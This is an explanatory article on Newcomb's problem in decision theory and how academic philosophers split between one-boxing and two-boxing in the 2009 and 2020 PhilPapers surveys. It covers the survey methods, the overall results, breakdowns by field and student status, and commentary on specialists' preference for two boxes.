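# How academic philosophers split on Newcomb's problem in the PhilPapers surveys

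## What is Newcomb's problem, and how did the surveys ask about it?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The agent must take either one box or two. A reliable predictor has already decided what to put in them, based on a forecast of the agent's choice. Philosophers have disagreed about the right answer for more than half a century. David Bourget and David Chalmers included the question in broad surveys of philosophical opinion that they sent to a large part of the profession in 2009 and 2020. They are the general editors of PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. In both years more respondents chose two boxes than one, but neither group was a majority of all respondents.

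### The problem and its two arguments

The American physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it to general attention in a paper of 1969. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of Arif Ahmed's 2018 collection of essays under that title, describes the usual version. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor with a very good record forecast which it would be. If the forecast was one box, the predictor put the million in the opaque box; if the forecast was two, the predictor left it empty. That gives four possible results:

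| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they split nearly evenly over what it was, each side thinking the other was "just being silly". Both sides can support their answer with a short calculation.

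The argument for taking only the opaque box is that it yields more money on average, even when the predictor is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes. An agent who takes only the opaque box finds the million there with probability *p*, so one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars on average. An agent who takes both boxes is sure of the $1,000 but gets the million only if the predictor is wrong, so two-boxing is worth 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000 dollars on average. One-boxing is therefore worth more whenever *p* is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. At 99%, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000.

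This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Its adherents weight each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. Taking one box is excellent news because people who do so nearly always end up rich.

The case for two-boxing is that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change whether the million is in the opaque box. Let *q* be the probability that it is there. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is. In each column of the payoff table, the figure for two-boxing is likewise $1,000 higher. Even an agent who feels certain of being the two-boxing type, and so expects the opaque box to be empty, would lose $1,000 by leaving the transparent box behind.

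This second calculation follows causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act that would cause the best expected outcome. Evidential decision theorists agree about the sums of money, but they let the probability of the million vary with the act, since the act is evidence of what the predictor forecast. Causal decision theorists use the same probability for both acts, since the act cannot alter a forecast made yesterday.

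Philosophers usually associate one-boxing with evidential decision theory and two-boxing with causal decision theory, but the match is inexact. Spencer describes an argument by Huw Price and Yang Liu that, if causation is in some way subjective, an agent who takes one box can count as causing the million to be there, in which case causal decision theory also recommends one box. Preston Greene, another contributor to Ahmed's collection, explores judging a decision theory by how well its followers fare. Greene thinks this standard leads to one-boxing when applied to dispositions to choose, and it then favours one box even when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Evidential decision theory doesn't recommend one box in that case, because an agent who can already see the money learns nothing about it from the choice. Survey respondents who answered "one box" may therefore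 have done so for any of several reasons.

### Whom the surveys polled

The first survey ran online from 8 November to 1 December 2009. Bourget and Chalmers (2014) explain in *What do philosophers believe?* that they would ideally have written to every professional philosopher in the world, but had no way to compile a list of them. Their target group was instead all regular faculty in 99 leading departments, 62 of them in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom. Eighty-nine were doctoral departments in English-speaking countries that scored 1.9 or more in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of graduate programmes. The organisers added the other ten, seven of them in continental Europe, because they were comparably strong in analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities.

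Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that this selection leans strongly towards analytic philosophy, and they present the results as a better guide to opinion in that tradition than outside it. Anyone could take the survey, and 3,226 people did, but the main results cover only the 931 respondents in the target group. Within the target group, men were more likely to reply than women (48% against 37.7%), and Australasians were more likely to reply than Canadians (55.6% against 41.5%). When the organisers corrected for such imbalances, the share choosing each main answer changed by less than one percentage point. Differences in response by gender and region therefore seem to have had little effect, but people with firm views on a given puzzle may still have been more likely to reply.

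When the second survey opened in October 2020, Bourget and Chalmers had a far larger database of philosophers, so they widened the target group. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, it now included the 6,112 regular faculty members of philosophy departments that had at least four members and offered an undergraduate degree. Another 1,573 people came from departments in other countries; they had to have published in English and have at least three colleagues who had done the same.

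Such a large change in the population would have spoiled any comparison with 2009, so the organisers defined a separate group of 100 departments, the 2009-comparable departments, using nearly the same ranking criteria as before. Philosophers in this group are more likely than those in the 2020 target group as a whole to be based in the United Kingdom and to be analytic in orientation, and less likely to be theists.

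| Group | Invited | Completed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 target group (99 departments) | 1,972 | 931 | 47.2% |
| 2020 target group | 7,685 | 1,785 | 23% |
| 2020, 2009-comparable departments | 2,407 | 648 | 27% |

The response rate fell steeply even between the two sets of leading departments, perhaps partly because the questionnaire was longer. It had 30 philosophical questions in 2009 and 100 in 2020. In 2020 every participant received the same 40 main questions and ten drawn at random from 60 more specialised ones, and could volunteer for more. Newcomb's problem was the only decision theory question in 2009 and one of the 40 main questions in 2020, so its 2020 figures do not depend on which participants volunteered for extra questions.

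### What respondents could answer

Respondents could "accept" or "lean toward" an answer to each question. Published summaries normally combine the two, so someone counted as a one-boxer may be convinced or have only a mild preference. The software shuffled the order of the questions and of the answers, so no option could gain an advantage by always appearing first.

In 2009, respondents who wanted neither of the listed answers could accept both, reject both, accept an intermediate view or accept some other alternative. They could say that the question was too unclear to answer, that there was no fact of the matter, or that they were undecided or insufficiently familiar with the issue. They could also choose a plain "other" or skip the question. The headline results group all of these responses under the label "other". For Newcomb's problem, that group includes both people who have studied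 the puzzle for years and remain undecided and people who have never come across it.

Before the second survey, Chalmers put a planning document online, *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), which announced that respondents would be able to select several answers more easily. The earlier form had offered only a blanket "accept both". The new one let respondents accept, reject, lean toward or lean against each option separately, and write in an alternative, though not everyone noticed these extra choices. In *Editors' thoughts*, their comments on the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers concede the common complaint that the listed options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and say they should perhaps have made the extra choices more prominent.

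Because of this change, PhilPapers reports two kinds of percentage. Inclusive figures count everyone who endorses an answer, including those who also endorse another. Exclusive figures leave out anyone who endorses more than one. The two differ widely on some questions. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, deontology, the view that morality rests on duties or rules, has 32.05% support inclusively and 19.70% exclusively, because many philosophers combine it with a rival theory. Few respondents endorsed both options on Newcomb's problem, so the exclusive figure for each answer is only about half a percentage point lower than the inclusive one, a difference of five or six people. PhilPapers uses exclusive figures to compare the two years, to match how the 2009 results were counted.

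The change in denominator matters much more. The main 2020 percentages leave out anyone who skipped a question or was insufficiently familiar with it. For Newcomb's problem, that removes 714 of the 1,785 respondents (40%), more than for any other main question, and leaves 1,071. The 2009 percentages count such people under "other". Both answers have higher headline percentages in 2020 than in 2009, but much of the increase comes from the smaller denominator. When the organisers compare the two years, they count these respondents under "other" for 2020 as well.

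### Seven words and a colon

The full question was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" It didn't include a description of the boxes, the sums of money or how often the predictor is right. It also didn't specify whether respondents should report what they would do or what it would be rational to do.

Other questions in the same survey were more explicit. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* for 2020 include the experience machine, another of Nozick's inventions, which would give its users any experiences they liked while the real world went on outside. That question added "would you enter?", which calls for a prediction about oneself. The footbridge question, in which pushing a man off a bridge would save five people on the track below, added "what ought one do?", which calls for a judgement about what is right. Even Sleeping Beauty, a probability puzzle no less technical than Newcomb's problem,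 came with a one-line summary of its set-up.

Bourget and Chalmers deliberately kept the questions short. They thought fuller descriptions would have required many more arbitrary choices and introduced new ambiguities. They also expected people to report the results using short labels, and thought these reports would be least misleading if the questions had used the same labels. These are fair reasons, and a philosopher who knows Newcomb's problem presumably remembers the payoffs of a million and a thousand dollars. Looking back on the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers wondered whether they should have asked if it is rational to enter the experience machine, but noted that "would you enter?" was Nozick's own wording. The same doubt applies more strongly to the Newcomb question, which didn't specify whether it was asking what respondents would do or what it is rational to do.

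The missing numbers don't matter to a convinced causal decision theorist, who holds that taking two boxes is better by the contents of the transparent box, whatever the predictor's accuracy or the size of the prize. For an evidential decision theorist, they can change the answer. With the standard sums, an evidential decision theorist would take one box if the predictor's accuracy were above 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than chance is enough. If the opaque box might hold only $2,000, the threshold rises to 0.75.

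People who are unsure which theory is correct may do something other than what they think is rational. Suppose a philosopher is 90% confident in causal decision theory and 10% confident in evidential decision theory, and assumes a perfect predictor. If causal decision theory is right, taking one box wastes $1,000. If evidential decision theory is right, taking two boxes costs $999,000 in expected value. Weighted by the philosopher's confidence, the loss is $900 for taking one box and $99,900 for taking two, so a cautious person might take one box while believing that taking two is probably rational. If the million were cut to $2,000, the weighted losses would be $900 and $100, and the same person would take both boxes. Whether it makes sense to weigh rival theories in dollars like this is open to dispute, but the reasoning is natural enough that some respondents may have followed it and answered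 that they would take one box but that taking two is rational.

The response options "accept" and "lean toward" are only slight evidence of what the organisers had in mind. They suit a thesis better than an act, but the survey also used them for "would you enter?", which plainly asked what respondents would do.

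## What did philosophers as a whole answer, and did opinion shift?

Two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers in both surveys, by about three to two in 2009 and five to four in 2020. The lead narrowed because the organisers polled a wider group of philosophers in 2020. In departments like those polled in 2009, the balance of opinion hardly shifted.

### The totals

In the 2009 target group, 292 of the 931 respondents (31.4%) chose two boxes, 198 (21.3%) chose one and 441 (47.4%) gave some other response, according to PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*. The two-box share among those who chose either one or two boxes was 59.6%.

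In the full 2020 target group, 418 people chose two boxes and 334 chose one, so 55.6% of those who picked either option chose two boxes. PhilPapers reports these answers as 39.0% and 31.2% because it counts them as shares of all 1,071 respondents who knew the problem and did not skip the question.

Most of the 2009 respondents who chose an answer held it firmly. Bourget and Chalmers report that 20.5% of the target group accepted two-boxing and 10.8% leaned toward it, while 11.7% accepted one-boxing and 9.6% leaned toward it. About 65% of two-boxers were firm, compared with 55% of one-boxers. Two-boxers made up 64% of the respondents who accepted an answer and 53% of those who leaned toward one.

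Newcomb's problem was one of only four questions out of 30 on which every listed answer had more firm supporters than people who only leaned toward it. The others concerned the existence of God, whether the mind is physical, and naturalism, roughly the view that philosophy is continuous with natural science. Yet Newcomb's problem also had the highest proportion of respondents who called themselves agnostic or undecided, at 13.3%. Relatively few philosophers who knew the puzzle had a mild preference.

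### The philosophers who chose neither answer

Half of the 2009 "other" group, about 219 people or 23.5% of all respondents, did not know the problem well enough to answer. Another 124 were undecided, 44 skipped the question and 19 found it too unclear to answer. The remaining 35 or so chose other options, such as rejecting both answers or holding that there is no fact of the matter. So very few philosophers had considered the choice between one box and two and rejected it as a bad question.

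In 2009, the only question less familiar to the target group than Newcomb's problem was whether the A-theory or the B-theory of time is correct, a dispute over whether the present is objectively special. On that question, 30.8% said they did not know the issue well enough to answer, compared with 4.5% for the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five) and 1.7% for free will. Among all 3,226 people who took the open 2009 survey, a group that included many students, 38.9% did not know Newcomb's problem well enough to answer.

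In the 2009 target group, 28% of respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem, compared with 40% in the full 2020 group. The 2020 survey reached many more departments outside the leading ones, so the increase does not show that philosophers had become less familiar with Newcomb's problem.

The remaining 2020 "other" responses came from people who did not say they were unfamiliar with the problem. The organisers' published tables list 323 of them (30.2% of the 1,071), but the PhilPapers website gives 30.81%, which is 330 people. The seven extra people appear to be those who gave a combined answer, such as accepting both one box and two. The website counts them under "other" as well as under any answer they endorsed, while the published tables count them only under the endorsed answers.

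Other questions show the same pattern. For the trolley problem, the website's "other" figure is 24.88%, which includes the 1.44% who combined views. Subtracting them gives the 23.4% in the published tables. For free will, subtracting the 2.16% who combined views from the website's 13.54% gives the published 11.4%. The discrepancy on Newcomb's problem is trivial, but it explains why two slightly different percentages circulate for the same survey.

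Including or excluding people who do not know the problem matters far more. The table gives the results for both years with and without them. The second row uses counts calculated from rounded percentages, and the 2020 rows add up to slightly more than 100% because a few people endorsed both answers.

| Target group | Respondents counted | Two boxes | One box | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Everyone (931) | 31.4% | 21.3% | 47.4% |
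| 2009 | Without skipped and unfamiliar (668) | 43.7% | 29.6% | 26.6% |
| 2020 | Everyone (1,785) | 23.4% | 18.7% | 58.1% |
| 2020 | Without skipped and unfamiliar (1,071) | 39.0% | 31.2% | 30.2% |

Two-boxing fell between 2009 and 2020, from 31.4% to 23.4% of everyone, or from 43.7% to 39.0% of those who knew the problem and answered. One-boxing fell from 21.3% to 18.7% of everyone but rose from 29.6% to 31.2% of the narrower group. The headline figures for two-boxing appear to show a rise, from 31.4% to 39.0%, because the 2009 figure is a share of everyone and the 2020 figure is a share of the narrower group.

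The two-box share avoids this difficulty because it leaves out everyone who chose neither answer. It fell from 59.6% to 55.6%, but this still compares 99 leading departments with a much broader population, and the organisers warn against making that comparison.

### Did opinion shift?

To compare the surveys fairly, the organisers compared the 2009 results with the 2020 results from the 2009-comparable departments, counting answers as they had in 2009. They also tracked members of the 2009 target group who responded again in 2020, wherever they then worked.

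| | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 31.4% | 31.2% | 35.0% | 33.5% |
| One box | 21.3% | 20.1% | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| Other | 47.4% | 48.7% | 41.9% | 44.8% |
| Two-box share | 59.6% | 60.8% | 60.2% | 60.7% |

In comparable departments, both answers lost a little support to "other". One-boxing lost more, so the two-box share among respondents who chose one of the two answers rose by about 1.2 points. The four-point fall in that share in the full results therefore disappears when only comparable departments are counted.

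The organisers mainly measure changes in opinion by "swing", which is an answer's relative strength in 2020 minus its relative strength in 2009. Relative strength is the answer's percentage minus the average percentage for all the listed answers to that question. Swing is useful because a general drift into or out of "other" affects all the listed answers, and subtracting the average removes the change they share.

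On Newcomb's problem in 2009, two-boxing had 31.4% and one-boxing 21.3%. The average was 26.35%, so two-boxing had a relative strength of 5.05 points. In the comparable departments in 2020, two-boxing had 31.2% and one-boxing 20.1%. The average was 25.65%, so two-boxing had a relative strength of 5.55 points. The swing was therefore 0.5 points toward two boxes and away from one. With only two listed answers, the swing is always half the change in the gap between them, and this gap grew from 10.1 points to 11.1.

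This shift is much smaller than the largest ones in the survey. Over the same period, opinion in comparable departments moved 6.7 points toward non-classical logic and 7.5 points away from invariantism, the view that the standards for knowing something do not vary with context.

The difference between the two-box shares in 2009 and 2020 is well within the range of chance. About 490 people in 2009 and 332 in the comparable departments in 2020 chose one box or two. If these were random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points either way. The data therefore give no sign of a shift, but they could not reliably detect one of three or four points.

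Philosophers could have changed their minds without changing the figures for departments, if those who retired or moved differed from those who replaced them. Among people who responded to both surveys, two-boxing fell by 1.5 points and one-boxing by 1.4, and the organisers report a swing of zero. The rounded percentages on this and other questions fit a group of 337 people. If that is the group's size, two-boxers fell from 118 to 113 and one-boxers from 78 to 73.

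These are net figures, so people who switched from one box to two would cancel out people who switched the other way. It seems unlikely that many people switched, given how many respondents held their view firmly in 2009. Across the whole survey, most swings among people who responded twice were under two points. The organisers take this to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views.

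The two-box share seems to have been lower in the full 2020 results because philosophers outside the comparable departments were almost evenly split. Subtraction gives a rough estimate of their answers, since nearly everyone in the comparable departments should also belong to the full target group. Removing that group leaves about 1,137 respondents, of whom some 210 chose two boxes and 199 chose one, a two-box share of 51%. Only 36% of these respondents picked one of the two answers, against 51% in the comparable departments.

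A gap as large as the one between 51% and 61% is unlikely to arise by chance. Philosophers outside the leading departments seem to be more evenly divided over Newcomb's problem, and including them lowered the overall percentage. The 2009 survey had no controlled sample of these philosophers, so there is no way to tell whether their opinions had changed.

### Could the people who did not reply change the picture?

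Some kinds of philosopher were much more likely than others to take part in the 2020 survey. The organisers compared each group's share of respondents with its share of the whole target group. The ratio was about 1.5 for those who work mainly in metaphysics and epistemology, broadly defined, and 0.73 for historians of philosophy. It was 1.12 for men and 0.77 for women.

The organisers corrected for the under-representation of some groups by giving their members' responses more weight and everyone else's less. They assigned respondents to broad fields by where they had published most, and estimated gender from first names. Among all respondents, including those who did not know the problem, the correction lowered two-boxing from 23.4% to 21.18% and one-boxing from 18.7% to 17.35%.

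Correcting for uneven participation by field and gender lowers support for both answers, because the over-represented groups were more likely to choose one of them. Among respondents who chose one of the two, the two-box share falls only from 55.6% to 55.0%. Uneven participation therefore seems to have exaggerated how many philosophers have a view about Newcomb's problem, but to have had little effect on the split between the two answers.

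The correction did not adjust for region, partly because the organisers had too little data to divide respondents three ways and partly because region was only weakly related to philosophical views. They sorted people into five broad fields, so the weights could not correct for an unusually high response rate from one small specialty within a field. The weights also could not correct for differences in temperament, such as if philosophers who enjoy puzzles are more likely both to fill in questionnaires and to favour a particular answer.

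The 2020 lead is small enough that non-respondents could reverse it. Some 5,900 members of the target group did not complete the survey. If one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers among them by 85 people, or 1.4 percentage points, one-boxers would be ahead in the target group as a whole. The 2009 lead is harder to reverse. Two-boxers were 94 ahead, and only 1,041 people did not reply, so one-boxers would need a lead of about nine points among them. There is no particular reason to think that non-respondents favour one box, but the claim that most philosophers with a view are two-boxers is safer for the leading departments of 2009 than for the wider profession.

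### How well did philosophers predict the result?

In late 2009 the organisers ran a second questionnaire, the Metasurvey, which asked philosophers to guess how the target group had answered. For each question, participants estimated the percentage who would choose each listed answer and the percentage who would give some other response. The participants included 216 members of the target group.

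Survey participants greatly underestimated how many of their colleagues would give "other" responses. Bourget and Chalmers suspected that this had more to do with how people fill in surveys than with their philosophical views, so they removed "other" from both the guesses and the results and rescaled the rest. After this adjustment, participants predicted on average that 60.0% would choose two boxes, and the true figure was 59.6%. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, a short commentary by Bourget and Chalmers, lists Newcomb's problem among just five questions on which the average guess was within 1.2 points of the result.

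Individual philosophers did much worse than the group. Their guesses for Newcomb's problem were off by an average of 15.7 points, slightly more than the 14.8-point average across all the questions. The group did well only because some people guessed far too high and others far too low. Someone who guessed 15.7 points too low would have put two-boxers at about 44% and thought one-boxers were ahead.

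On other questions the errors did not cancel out. Participants expected 67.0% support for scientific realism, roughly the view that successful scientific theories are true descriptions of the world, but the actual figure was 86.6%. Philosophers as a group had no such misconception about Newcomb's problem, though many individuals badly misjudged how their colleagues would answer.

Wishful thinking does not seem to explain the errors. Across the Metasurvey's 30 questions, participants on average underestimated support for their own views by 2.5 points and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4. One-boxers and two-boxers may not have followed this pattern when guessing about each other.

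## How do decision theorists and other groups of philosophers answer?

Among specialists in decision theory, two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers by more than two to one in 2009 and by more than three to one in 2020. The two-boxers' lead in 2020 was at least 50 percentage points, while no other field had a lead of more than 31 points. Most of the other differences between fields are too small to interpret because each field had so few respondents.

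### The specialists

Respondents chose their own areas of specialisation from a list, and in 2009 they could name up to six. A "specialist" in decision theory is therefore anyone who named it, including an ethicist or epistemologist with a side interest. Bourget and Chalmers counted 31 decision theory specialists and 234 metaphysics specialists in the 2009 target group.

Of the 31 decision theorists, 13 accepted two boxes and six leaned that way, while seven accepted one box and one leaned toward it. Two were undecided and two gave some other response. These four make up the 13% of specialists counted as "other", compared with 47% of the whole target group. Across the 2009 survey, specialists were slightly more likely than non-specialists to reject the choice between the listed answers (15.4% against 12.2%), but at most two of the decision theorists (6%) did so on Newcomb's problem.

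*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, gives the 2020 figures by field. In the full target group, 73% of 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one. (The post gives the difference as 58 points, but it is 52.) In the 2009-comparable departments, 73% of 22 decision theorists chose two boxes and 23% chose one. One of the 22 endorsed both answers, and two were undecided.

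The table shows these results as numbers of people, along with the two-box share for specialists and for everyone else. The 2020 numbers come from rounded percentages.

| Group | Specialists | Two boxes | One box | Specialists' two-box share | Everyone else's two-box share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 target group | 31 | 19 | 8 | 70% | 59% |
| 2020 target group | 48 | 35 | 10 | 78% | 54% |
| 2020, 2009-comparable departments | 22 | 16 | 5 | 76% | 60% |

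### How large is the specialist effect?

The organisers compared specialists with non-specialists on every question. They left out "other" responses because specialists are much less likely to be unfamiliar with a problem in their own field, and that difference would distort a comparison of opinions. Among those in the 2020 target group who endorsed an answer, 22.7% of decision theorists chose one box, compared with 46.1% of non-specialists.

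This gap of 23.4 points is among the largest in the survey. The largest by far is in philosophy of religion, where 77.8% of specialists and 17.0% of non-specialists endorsed theism. The gap on Newcomb's problem is close to that in aesthetics, where 75.0% of specialists and 52.6% of non-specialists held that aesthetic value is objective.

The percentages are consistent with 44 specialists endorsing an answer, 10 of them one-boxing. With so few people, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 13 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 10 to 36 points but is very unlikely to be zero.

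The 2009 evidence is much weaker. The gap was 11 points, only slightly above the average of 9.3 for all 30 questions. Its margin of error was about 18 points, so on its own it could easily have arisen by chance.

The gap seems to have doubled between the surveys, but much of the increase comes from the 2020 target group, which was wider and more evenly divided. Among 2020 respondents from departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, the gap was about 16 points, and non-specialists answered much as they had in 2009. The 16-point figure depends on only 22 specialists, so it is compatible with no change in the gap.

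### A large gap and a small correlation

The organisers also report a correlation of −0.13 (on a scale from −1 to 1) between specialising in decision theory and choosing one box, based on 964 respondents. A correlation depends on the size of the groups as well as the difference between them, so it can be this weak even with a gap of 23 points.

If each person either is or is not a specialist, and chooses either one box or two, the correlation is

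*r* = *d* × √[*s*(1 − *s*) / *p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *d* is the difference in the rate of one-boxing between specialists and other respondents, *s* is the proportion of respondents who are specialists, and *p* is the proportion who choose one box. In 2020, *d* was −0.234, *s* was about 0.059 and *p* was about 0.447, which gives a correlation of −0.11. If half the respondents had been specialists and *d* had stayed the same, the correlation would have been about −0.25.

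The organisers' figure is slightly stronger than −0.11 because they gave firm answers more weight than leanings and counted undecided respondents as neutral.

Specialisation in decision theory explains less than 2% of the variation in answers across the profession, because about 94% of those who picked an answer do not specialise in it. It is much more informative about the specialists' own answers. Bourget and Chalmers similarly warn that small correlations in the 2009 survey can reflect sizeable differences between groups. For example, 70.2% of non-cognitivists, who deny that moral judgements express beliefs, were naturalists, compared with 51.7% of cognitivists, which gave a correlation of 0.204.

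### Did decision theorists move toward two boxes?

Support for two-boxing among the specialists surveyed rose from 61% (19 of 31) in 2009 to 73% (35 of 48) in 2020, and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* suggests that two-boxing had become more popular among specialists. The samples are too small to establish this. If they were random, the 95% intervals would be 44% to 76% for 2009 and 59% to 83% for 2020, and the 12-point increase would have a margin of error of about 21 points.

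The two percentages also have different denominators, since only the 2009 figure counts everyone. This does not affect the two-box share, which rose by only about seven points, from 70.4% to 77.8%.

The 48 specialists in 2020 also came from a much broader range of departments than the 31 in 2009. Restricting the 2020 results to comparable departments removes that difference but leaves only 22 people, of whom 16 were two-boxers (73%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 87%). If three of those 16 had answered differently, the figure would have been 59%, slightly lower than in 2009.

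### Other fields

The same post lists results for 26 other fields in the 2009-comparable departments, leaving out people who skipped the question or did not know the problem. It ranks the fields by how far two-boxing led one-boxing, but the table below orders them by number of respondents and adds an approximate 95% margin of error for each lead. These margins are rough for the smallest groups. Many people belong to several groups because they could name more than one specialty.

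| Field | Respondents | One box | Two boxes | Two-box lead (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 470 | 28% | 43% | 15 | ±7 |
| Epistemology | 129 | 32% | 47% | 15 | ±15 |
| Metaphysics | 123 | 32% | 44% | 12 | ±15 |
| Normative ethics | 102 | 32% | 42% | 10 | ±17 |
| Philosophy of language | 100 | 25% | 47% | 22 | ±16 |
| Philosophy of mind | 96 | 25% | 45% | 20 | ±16 |
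| Meta-ethics | 72 | 29% | 43% | 14 | ±19 |
| Social and political philosophy | 62 | 19% | 48% | 29 | ±19 |
| Logic | 58 | 26% | 43% | 17 | ±21 |
| General philosophy of science | 53 | 26% | 51% | 25 | ±23 |
| Applied ethics | 50 | 34% | 38% | 4 | ±23 |
| Philosophy of cognitive science | 50 | 32% | 36% | 4 | ±23 |
| 17th/18th-century philosophy | 39 | 31% | 36% | 5 | ±26 |
| Philosophy of action | 32 | 28% | 47% | 19 | ±29 |
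| Philosophy of physical science | 25 | 28% | 44% | 16 | ±33 |
| Philosophy of social science | 24 | 33% | 58% | 25 | ±37 |
| 20th-century philosophy | 23 | 13% | 43% | 30 | ±28 |
| Metaphilosophy | 23 | 35% | 39% | 4 | ±35 |
| Philosophy of biology | 20 | 30% | 55% | 25 | ±39 |
| Philosophy of mathematics | 19 | 32% | 37% | 5 | ±37 |
| Greek and Roman philosophy | 17 | 41% | 29% | −12 | ±39 |
| Philosophy of religion | 15 | 33% | 40% | 7 | ±43 |
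| Philosophy of law | 14 | 14% | 43% | 29 | ±37 |
| Aesthetics | 14 | 29% | 21% | −8 | ±37 |
| Philosophy of gender, race and sexuality | 13 | 23% | 54% | 31 | ±45 |
| 19th-century philosophy | 10 | 10% | 30% | 20 | ±37 |
| Philosophy of computing and information | 5 | 20% | 40% | 20 | ±66 |

The 13 fields with 25 or fewer respondents are too small to interpret. Philosophy of gender, race and sexuality has the largest two-box lead in the table, but only seven people there chose two boxes and three chose one. One-boxers are ahead only in Greek and Roman philosophy, by seven people to five, and in aesthetics, by four to three, where one person switching to two boxes would reverse the lead.

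Even among the larger fields, the ranking may be mostly noise. Social and political philosophers have a lead of 29 points and philosophers of cognitive science have one of 4, but neither differs from the 15-point lead for all fields by more than its margin of error. The same is true of every other field in the table. For philosophy of computing, the post also gives results from the full target group, where 50% of specialists chose two boxes and 22% chose one, but that group had only 18 people.

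Decision theorists are the only specialists who clearly differ from the rest. Among those in the target group, two-boxing led one-boxing by 52 points, with a margin of error of about 23 points. Its lead in the whole target group was 8 points.

### Students

Philosophy undergraduates who chose either one box or two in 2009 were almost evenly divided. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, another LessWrong post, reports that 40 of the 217 undergraduates who took the open survey chose one box, 35 chose two and 142 gave another response. Of those 142, 114 said they did not know the problem well enough to answer.

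The students' two-box share was therefore 47%, compared with 60% for the faculty target group. The 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is only slightly larger than chance would readily produce. The students were also volunteers, many of them probably recruited through PhilPapers, and may not have been typical philosophy undergraduates. They held their answers less firmly than the faculty did. Among respondents who chose one box or two, 47% of students accepted their answer outright, compared with 61% of faculty.

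The survey did not follow these students into their careers, so it can't show whether philosophers change their minds as they train or whether two-boxers are more likely to stay in philosophy. Age seems to matter little among professionals, since the organisers' lists of the answers most strongly correlated with year of birth don't include Newcomb's problem in either survey. Their lists for gender and region don't include it either, though weaker associations could exist.

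### Views that go with one-boxing

In the 2020 target group, 112 supporters of virtue ethics, which puts character at the centre of morality, chose one box and 100 chose two. Among those in the target group who picked an answer, about 53% of virtue ethicists chose one box, compared with 41% of everyone else.

Communitarians, who give special weight to community in politics, favoured one box by 84 to 67. So did philosophers who thought the best reply to scepticism about the external world was pragmatic, by 51 to 37. People who thought it permissible to eat both meat and other animal products split evenly, with 168 on each side. One-boxers also led in some groups that are too small to interpret, such as followers of Marx, who split eight to two.

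These examples come from the survey site's list of views most strongly correlated with answers to Newcomb's problem. The survey allows so many pairings of views that some correlations will have arisen by chance.

In 2009, theists with an opinion mostly chose one box, while atheists favoured two. The correlation between atheism and two-boxing was 0.125, based on 655 pairs of answers. Its *p*-value was 0.001, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would arise about once in a thousand times if the two views were unrelated. Bourget and Chalmers point out that the 2009 survey had 2,023 potentially correlated pairs of answers, so about two would reach that level by chance.

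Two-boxers in 2009 were also more likely to think that the mind is physical. A factor analysis of the same answers, which identifies views that tend to occur together, grouped two-boxing with support for classical logic and invariantism about knowledge.

Decision theorists were more likely than faculty in general to be atheists and to think that the mind is physical, according to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*. Their broader philosophical views may therefore explain some of the gap between their answers to Newcomb's problem and those of other philosophers. The published comparisons consider only two answers or characteristics at a time, so they can't separate the effect of those views from the effect of studying decision theory.

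## What have commentators concluded from the numbers?

Commentators have mostly argued about the specialists' preference for two boxes. Some take it as evidence that two-boxing is rational, and others as evidence that academic decision theory has gone wrong. The survey figures can't settle this, because they don't show why specialists answer as they do. Another difficulty is that in experiments on non-philosophers, small changes in how the problem is presented seem to reverse the majority.

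Spencer concludes that the 2009 survey found a divide in the profession as a whole similar to the one Nozick saw among his friends and students. That is roughly right for philosophers who picked an answer, though two-boxers had a clearer lead in the survey.

### Should one-boxers defer to specialists?

Carl Shulman would take one box himself, but in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* (2013) he noted that two-boxing became more common with expertise, from undergraduates to faculty to decision theorists. He thought that ordinary rules of thumb about expert opinion gave him a reason to re-examine his view. He also pointed out that two-boxers were more likely to hold other opinions popular on LessWrong, such as atheism, which makes it harder for the site's readers to dismiss them as poor reasoners.

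In LessWrong's 2012 survey, 726 readers chose one box and 78 chose two. Shulman guessed that graduate students in decision theory would move toward one box if they read computer science research on programs that can inspect each other's code, but he doubted that this would turn a clear majority for two boxes into a nine-to-one majority for one. Nearly every LessWrong post on the subject had argued for one-boxing or assumed it, so he suspected that one-sided reading and social pressure explained part of the difference.

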